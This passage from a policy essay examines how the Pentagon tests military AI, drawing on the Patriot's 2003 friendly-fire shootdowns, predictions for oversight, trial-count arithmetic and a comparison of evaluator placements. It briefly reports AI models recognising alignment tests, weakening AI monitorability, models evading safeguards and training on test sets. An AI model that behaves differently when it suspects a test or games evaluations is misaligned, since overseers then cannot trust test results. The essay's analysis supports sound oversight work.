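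If Congress writes the command's purchasing powers into law, it could settle this by naming an operational tester or by requiring the commander to accept known deficiencies personally, as it did for Special Operations Command's rapid purchases. But West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". In that case, existing testing laws would still apply, but Congress would not have added any rules for the new buyer.

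## What the history predicts for military AI

Earlier programs offer some basis for guessing how well the Pentagon will test the new command's drones and the military's other AI. The nearest precedent is the Patriot, an Army air-defense system that entered service in 1984 with software that could choose and fire at targets. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot in 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). The Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where it could easily confuse one kind of object with another, so the Army told the first Patriot crews not to use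 the automatic mode.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. Soldiers told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home very confident in the system. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation in air defense. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

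On March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending toward its base, killing both airmen. The crew had seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad because programmers had based it on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq had. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, which answers a coded radio signal, had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the battery crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft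 as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

Commanders then had some batteries keep their launchers on standby and leave the software in automatic mode. When interference made a false ballistic missile appear on radar, a battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile searched for the false target, homed in on a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The units had adopted the precaution in the middle of a campaign, and a short trial on a range could have shown the officer what his order would do.

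The Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged that it had destroyed eight of the nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and some 60 batteries monitored them. The board put the number of possible encounters in the millions. If there were two million encounters, two mistakes would be an error rate of one in a million, which no ordinary test could measure.

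The Army had evidence of the faults even without measuring the rate. Friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. Hawley writes that operational tests after 1991 had produced some of the same kinds of incident. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he reports that his laboratory's team traced the crews' errors to decisions that developers, software engineers, testers and trainers had made years earlier. Hawley had predicted the trouble, so he has some interest in this account, but the board and the British inquiry also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

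Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described the Patriot as automated with a human override. An override helps little when the crew has one minute to use it and habitually agrees with the machine. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The Patriot was an ordinary Army program, and its operational tests exposed the problem, but nobody could refuse to let the system operate until the Army fixed it. Hawley was in much the same position as Sandia's engineers, because he knew about the problem but had no veto. After 2003 the Army added a control that requires an operator to approve each shot, and it taught crews to question the software. Yet in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests whenever events did not follow the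 script.

### Five predictions

The cases support five predictions about American military AI. The percentages are rough judgments because there are only about a dozen cases, and most became known after something went wrong.

There is about a 70 percent chance that, through the end of 2028, most AI systems for choosing targets that stay with the Pentagon's central AI office will skip an independent operational test, while most that a military service takes over will get one. The Missile Defense Agency kept its homeland interceptors, so it never had to satisfy a new owner, but the Space Force could insist that the agency's Alaska radar meet its requirements. Maven is the system to watch for this prediction. The Predator shows how the prediction could fail, since the Air Force took over the drone and still scheduled full production before the operational test.

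**The Pentagon test office will probably hold on to its staff better than the AI office's own evaluators.** There is about a 60 percent chance that, at the end of 2028, the AI office's Responsible AI division will have fewer than the ten people it is allowed and the Pentagon test office will have at least the 45 civilian positions it had in January 2026. This prediction is based on the developmental test office, which had little protection in law and disappeared for ten years. The 2025 cuts at the Pentagon test office, where Military Times counted six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, are evidence against it. But that office still has duties in law and has partly recovered, while only a memo provides for the AI division's positions.

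**The Pentagon test office will probably not oversee most of the new command's drones.** There is about an 85 percent chance that no more than a quarter of the kinds of drone Autonomous Warfare Command buys by October 2029 will appear on the office's oversight list. The list already leaves out most middle tier programs, and the command's purchases will probably be smaller than those. The prediction would fail if officials grouped the drones into one major program or if Congress required the office to oversee them. The list is no longer public, so an organization like GAO would have to count the drones on it.

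The next time an AI-enabled American weapon kills friendly troops and the Pentagon publishes its investigation, there is about a 75 percent chance that the investigators will report that testers, researchers or users had already come across the same kind of fault. This was true of the Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment, the space shuttle's foam and the Nimrod's fuel leaks. Hindsight makes the prediction more likely to come true, because an investigator who reads thousands of old reports will often find one that seems to fit.

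There is about an 80 percent chance that, through 2030, the Pentagon will not let engineers refuse to certify AI-enabled weapons unless such a weapon first kills Americans or allies in a publicly known accident. Navy engineers have this power over submarines, but they got it after the *Thresher* sank, and Britain made a similar change after the Nimrod fire. The estimate is not higher mainly because Naval Reactors gained strong safety authority without an accident first.

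### Where AI differs from earlier weapons

American testing law depends on officials deciding at some point to buy a finished design in quantity. An AI model may never reach that point, because its maker replaces it every few months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that this makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete.

This difference makes weak testing more likely, since the Missile Defense Agency escaped the testing law in a similar way, by never leaving research and development. Trump's June 2026 memorandum offers a partial remedy. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers could therefore examine a version that stays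 the same, but the Pentagon's own 30-day rule pushes units to replace it soon afterwards.

Vendors also control the AI models they supply. The Army owned the Bradleys it fired at in tests and could have fired at more of them, but it cannot examine the inner workings of a commercial AI model without the company's help. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the government as a large customer of technology that it did not design and cannot replicate. Contractors have withheld data on earlier weapons, but the government could usually take the hardware apart.

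The Pentagon has some bargaining power because it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026. It may not be using that power well. GAO found in 2026 that the department was not prepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked, because its policies did not require it to.

That fall, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon when a model had evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would also have to disclose any worrying behavior within seven days of finding it material, though they would decide what counts as material. These reports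 would give testers a list of known faults to look for, which the Patriot's crews never had.

One model can also serve many missions. The Sergeant York only had to shoot down aircraft, but the same commercial model may summarize reports for one unit and rank targets for another. Kane and Chaudhry write that U.S. Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. That averages one target every 86 seconds, not much longer than the Patriot crew had, although many people could have checked targets at the same time. A fault in a shared model could affect every mission at once, but a clerk who notices the fault in a memo might warn the people choosing targets.

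Unlike a Bradley, which burns the same way whether or not anyone is measuring, an AI model may recognize a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend, in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, but testers can no longer assume that it would behave the same way in the field.

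One answer is to monitor models in use, often by having a second AI model review the first one's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The problem mainly concerns general-purpose models that act as agents, because a small program that only labels radar tracks cannot reason about whether it is in a test.

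Other differences make AI easier to test and repair. Engineers can replay thousands of recorded encounters through a model overnight, while each shot at a Bradley used up an expensive target. They can also send a fix to every gun truck in a day, while the Army had to refit Bradleys one by one. Finding a fault late should therefore cost less than it did with earlier weapons, and managers should have less reason to play it down.

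### How many trials a new model needs

Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that the gun truck's software identifies friendly helicopters correctly at least 99 percent of the time, and they will accept no mistakes in the test. Software that is right exactly 99 percent of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a mistake. Testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent or less, so that a perfect score is unlikely to be luck. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is about 298.1, they need 299 trials.

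| Reliability to show, at 95 percent confidence | Trials without a mistake | Trials per day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 299 | 10 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 | 100 |
| 99.99 percent | 29,956 | 999 |

Ten trials a day covers only one mission. A model's score on helicopters is weak evidence of how well it ranks targets or reads maintenance records. If the department used one model for ten missions and wanted 99 percent reliability in each, testers would need 2,990 trials. If the model also had to be that reliable in each mission by day, at night, in rain and in snow, they would need 11,960, or about 400 a day under the 30-day rule.

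Running 299 trials is feasible for office work, because a few people can mark hundreds of answers in a day. Trials with real aircraft are much slower. The Army got 51 valid trials from the Sergeant York's operational test, which lasted about three months. At that pace, 299 trials would take about a year and a half.

The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one helicopter are closer to a single trial than to 300, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

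A test that allows no mistakes can also fail good models. A model that is right 99.5 percent of the time makes half as many errors as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without one. If testers allow one mistake, they need 473 trials instead. A 30-day limit leaves little time for a second attempt, so an official who likes the model will be tempted to explain the mistake away, much as the Army's body armor official chose which plates to count.

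99 percent is also a low standard for a gun. If 20 friendly helicopters flew past the truck each day, software that just met it would misidentify one every five days on average. The crew would have to catch each of those errors, and the Patriot's history gives little reason to expect them to.

Reusable test sets can save much of this work. Once the Army has recorded 3,000 varied encounters and labeled them correctly, it can run every new model through them in hours. Testers can also compare the new model's answers with the old one's and spend their flying time on the cases where they differ. This comparison would miss any mistake the two models share, but it would make better use of a few days on a range than starting again.

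The calculated savings depend on the model never having seen the test. A company that learns what is in the set may train its next model on it, deliberately or not. Testers can guard against this by keeping the examples secret and regularly replacing some of them. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology has taken a step in this direction. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the institute's platform would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

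Repeated testing also creates more chances for a model to pass by luck. Eight companies that each released a model every three months would produce 32 models a year. If each model were right exactly 99 percent of the time, one or two of the 32 would still, on average, get a perfect score on 299 trials.

Recordings also cannot show what a crew will do. The Navy pilot died partly because an officer misunderstood what his order would make the software do, and replaying radar data would not have exposed that. Hawley recommends that the Army test the crew and the machine together, in the organization that will use them. Some of this testing could happen in a simulator, but people learn slowly, and a crew that has just learned where one model goes wrong would have to start again with the next model.

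### Where to put the evaluators

The table rates six possible organizational placements for AI evaluators on the five parts of independence. The ratings are judgments about how free each would be, in December 2026, from the officials who want to field a system.

| Home | Appointment | Money | Access | Publication | Power to stop a system | What its people know best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
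| The program itself | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Only if the manager agrees | The system and its users |
| Research office, such as the Pentagon's AI office | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak | AI models |
| Pentagon test office | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Can delay major programs | Realistic combat trials |
| NSA | Moderate | Moderate | Strong on secret networks | Weak | None | Attacks on software and networks |
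| Commerce Department center | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate | None | AI models |
| Outside body | Strong | Depends on its contract | Weak | Moderate | None | Varies |

The program is best placed to do early testing. Hawley describes the usual process as an "irreversible waterfall", in which most serious evaluation comes just before a formal decision, when it is too late to change the design. He thinks the right division of work between people and machines usually emerges by trial and error with prototypes, which only the program can organize. His own experience shows the weakness of leaving testing to the program, because the Army heard his warnings for years before anyone died.

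Supporters of the research office stress speed. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said its move under the research chief had created a "great opportunity for us to move much more quickly". The office could also build test sets once and share them with every service. According to GAO, its policy staff already use "sandboxes", joint efforts with other agencies that check AI uses against existing rules and look for safety problems. But the office's main job is to spread AI, so each bad test result would count against its own record.

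The case for the Pentagon test office is that it evaluates troops as well as machines and can report its findings to Congress. Hawley quotes J. Michael Gilmore, then its director, reporting after a test that the Patriot had become so complex that it needed operators with more expertise than the Army's training provided. An evaluator who looked only at the software would have missed that problem. The office's weaknesses are that it is small and that most of its experience is with conventional weapons.

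Nguyen supports testing inside the national security agencies, because the government has to verify technology it cannot build. He wants them to have independent evaluators, standard methods and a dedicated test range. The NSA could do some of this on secret networks, using what it knows about real attackers, and companies might trust it with sensitive details. But it would also be the testing organization least likely to tell the public about a failure.

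The Biden administration preferred to have the Commerce Department test AI models. A company may be franker with an agency that is not its customer, and the Pentagon cannot cut the budget of the department's testing center. The center's staff do not see military missions, though, so they could report that a model is easy to fool but not whether a gun crew would notice the mistake.

An outside body can hire people whom the government struggles to attract. Britain's AISI, a government institute outside the defense ministry, has recruited more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to leading models. An American version might resemble the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets. It would be vulnerable because the Pentagon could end its contract as abruptly as it ended the test office's contractor support in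 2025. QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod points to another risk, that an outside body that depends on its client may sign off on documents without reading them.

No single organization is good at every kind of testing, so the gun truck would probably need several. The Commerce center could test a model once for general weaknesses on behalf of all its users. The NSA could try to fool it, and the Army's testers could put a crew in the truck and fly helicopters past. Their findings might conflict, and someone would then have to decide whether the truck was safe enough. Kane and Chaudhry note that Trump's memorandum made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars but named no office responsible for it.
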